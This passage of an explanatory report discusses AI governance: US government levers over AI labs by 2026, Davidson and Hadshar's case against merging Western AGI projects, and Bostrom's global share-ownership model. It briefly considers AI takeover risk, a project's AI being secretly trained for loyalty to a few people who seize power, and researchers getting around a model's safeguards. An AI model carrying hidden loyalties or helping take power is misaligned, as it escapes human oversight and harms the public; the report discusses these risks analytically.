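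| Lever | Mild form | Severe form | Position in the US by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Early access to models | Permanent government staff inside laboratories | Early access, formally voluntary |
| Customers | Reports on major customers | Government as sole distributor | Temporary ban on foreign users of two models; officials consulted on GPT-5.6's first customers |
| Development | Reports on large training runs | Ban on some research | No mandatory licensing |
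| Management | Government advisers | Officials on boards or choosing executives | No known appointments |
| Staff | Security clearances | Government allocation of researchers | Clearances for classified work |
| Shares | Minority stake | Full purchase | Talks only |

So far, this forecast has been more accurate than Aschenbrenner's prediction of a single national project. Government control grew step by step, mostly for security reasons, and the companies stayed private. But the researchers thought economic and social stability would matter less than security in the government's choice of levers. The push for public shareholdings instead came largely from anger about jobs and wealth, and partly from the companies themselves.

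They also predicted that the United States would not slow frontier development without an agreement that included China. That is still roughly correct, because the government delayed releases in 2026 but let companies keep training new models.

The forecast is hard to prove wrong because it covers forms of government control ranging from an ordinary contract to a complete takeover. An early critic objected that most industries face plenty of regulation without anyone calling them nationalised. The term is more useful if it refers only to cases where officials make decisions that a company would normally make itself, such as who may buy its product.

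When the government directs a developer informally, it can be difficult to hold anyone responsible. Tom's Hardware reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned OpenAI's Sam Altman not to release GPT-5.6 without prior approval, but a White House official later said that no permission was required. If the delay in releasing the model had harmed hospitals that needed it, OpenAI could have blamed the government, and the government could have said that OpenAI had decided for itself. A published order at least gives courts and legislators something to examine. If the government owned shares in the company, responsibility would be even less clear, because officials could present a demand as advice from an investor.

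### One Western project or several?

Davidson and Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, examine whether Western countries should merge their AGI projects into one. They compare a single merged project with separate projects on four points.

A merger would reduce racing among Western firms, though perhaps not by much, because teams inside one project can still compete and regulation could restrain separate companies without a merger. Competition also has some safety benefits, since companies examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible and may win customers with safer products. In 2026, for example, Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

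Merging Western AI development into one government project could lengthen or shorten the US lead over China. Pooling the West's chips might increase the lead and leave more time to pause before superintelligence. But a large project could be slow and bureaucratic, and China might speed up in response. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it politically harder to use its lead for a pause.

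Whether a single project would be safer from theft is similarly uncertain. It would have fewer systems to defend and more help from intelligence agencies, but it would also attract earlier and more serious attacks. If it grew very large, spies would have more employees and buildings to target. Davidson and Hadshar think a merger would do more to keep models from terrorists than from China, which has the skill and the motive to keep trying. They add that the government could protect several companies or require them to protect themselves.

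They worry most about concentration of power. A single project would have no domestic rival with the expertise to expose its misconduct. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems, so other people and institutions would fall behind it in ability. The project and the government would work more closely together and be less independent of each other. In the worst case, someone could secretly train the project's AI to be loyal to a few people, who could then use it to seize power permanently. Congress could write rules against this, but a project with that much power might ignore them. Competition is harder to escape, because a company can't choose to have no competitors.

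Davidson and Hadshar conclude that a merger would probably do more harm than good because of this concentration of power. They stress that they are very unsure, and name several ways in which they could be wrong:

- Only a single project may be able to protect its models from theft.
- Governments may fail to regulate racing between companies.
- China may be unable to speed up much, in which case a merger would increase the American lead.
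- Someone may design a single project with reliable limits on its power.
- A takeover by AI, or the spread of extremely dangerous technology, may be so likely or so harmful that preventing it matters more than preventing a dictatorship.

Whether a merger is worthwhile depends partly on how much it changes each risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a merger cut the chance of an AI takeover from 10 to 8 per cent but raised the chance of permanent dictatorship from 2 to 5 per cent. It would be worthwhile only if a takeover was more than one and a half times as bad as a dictatorship. Davidson and Hadshar put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent. People who consider it much higher have more reason to accept a merger.

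The argument also depends on separate companies being independent centres of power. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, which it took to court, is some evidence that they are, since a laboratory inside a government project could hardly have sued its own sponsor. But if every company needs the same officials' goodwill to release a model, having several companies provides less protection than it appears to.

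### Selling shares to the world

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes a different way to spread control. One or more companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and people and governments around the world, including rivals of the United States, could buy shares. Some shares might carry one vote and others ten or a thousand. The company could reserve shares with more votes for founders and for citizens of countries that accept common rules on responsible AI. No single country could own more than, say, 20 per cent.

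The host government could still block unsafe products or halt development, but it would promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreign shareholders to sell. Sanders's bill would be close to what Bostrom wants to rule out. To make the promise more believable, the company could put data centres abroad and give foreign governments keys to its machines. If nine countries held keys and the machines needed signals from at least four to keep running, any six countries could shut them down by withholding their signals.

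Bostrom argues that worldwide share ownership of an AI company is fairer than an American national project, which would exclude the 95.8 per cent of humanity who live elsewhere. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. An American project would score about 0.96 even if every American had an equal share, while worldwide share ownership scores roughly 0.90 to 0.92. The difference is small, and the comparison does not distinguish between money and political influence. The richest 1 per cent own almost half of the world's wealth and could buy votes in the company that poorer people could not afford.

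Bostrom also expects his model to provide better checks on power, because both the company and the government could resist abuses, and a listed company is more open than a secret programme. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and Vice President Harry Truman learned of it after President Roosevelt died. Bostrom thinks an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre, would be fairer to other countries but slow to set up and hard to protect from spies. Intelsat, an international satellite consortium in which countries had votes roughly in proportion to their investment, is closer to his model, but private citizens could not invest in it directly.

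Foreign shareholders might feel less need to race or sabotage, though Bostrom accepts that rivals would probably continue their own projects. Shareholders would also still depend on the host government. For example, the American directive of June 2026 would have barred a foreign investor in Anthropic from using Fable 5, regardless of how many shares that person owned.

His plan also relies on the conflict of interest that worries critics of public shareholdings. He wants political and business leaders to own shares so that they will defend the company against seizure. Those leaders would lose money if a regulator ordered a long pause, and they would have the influence to oppose the pause.
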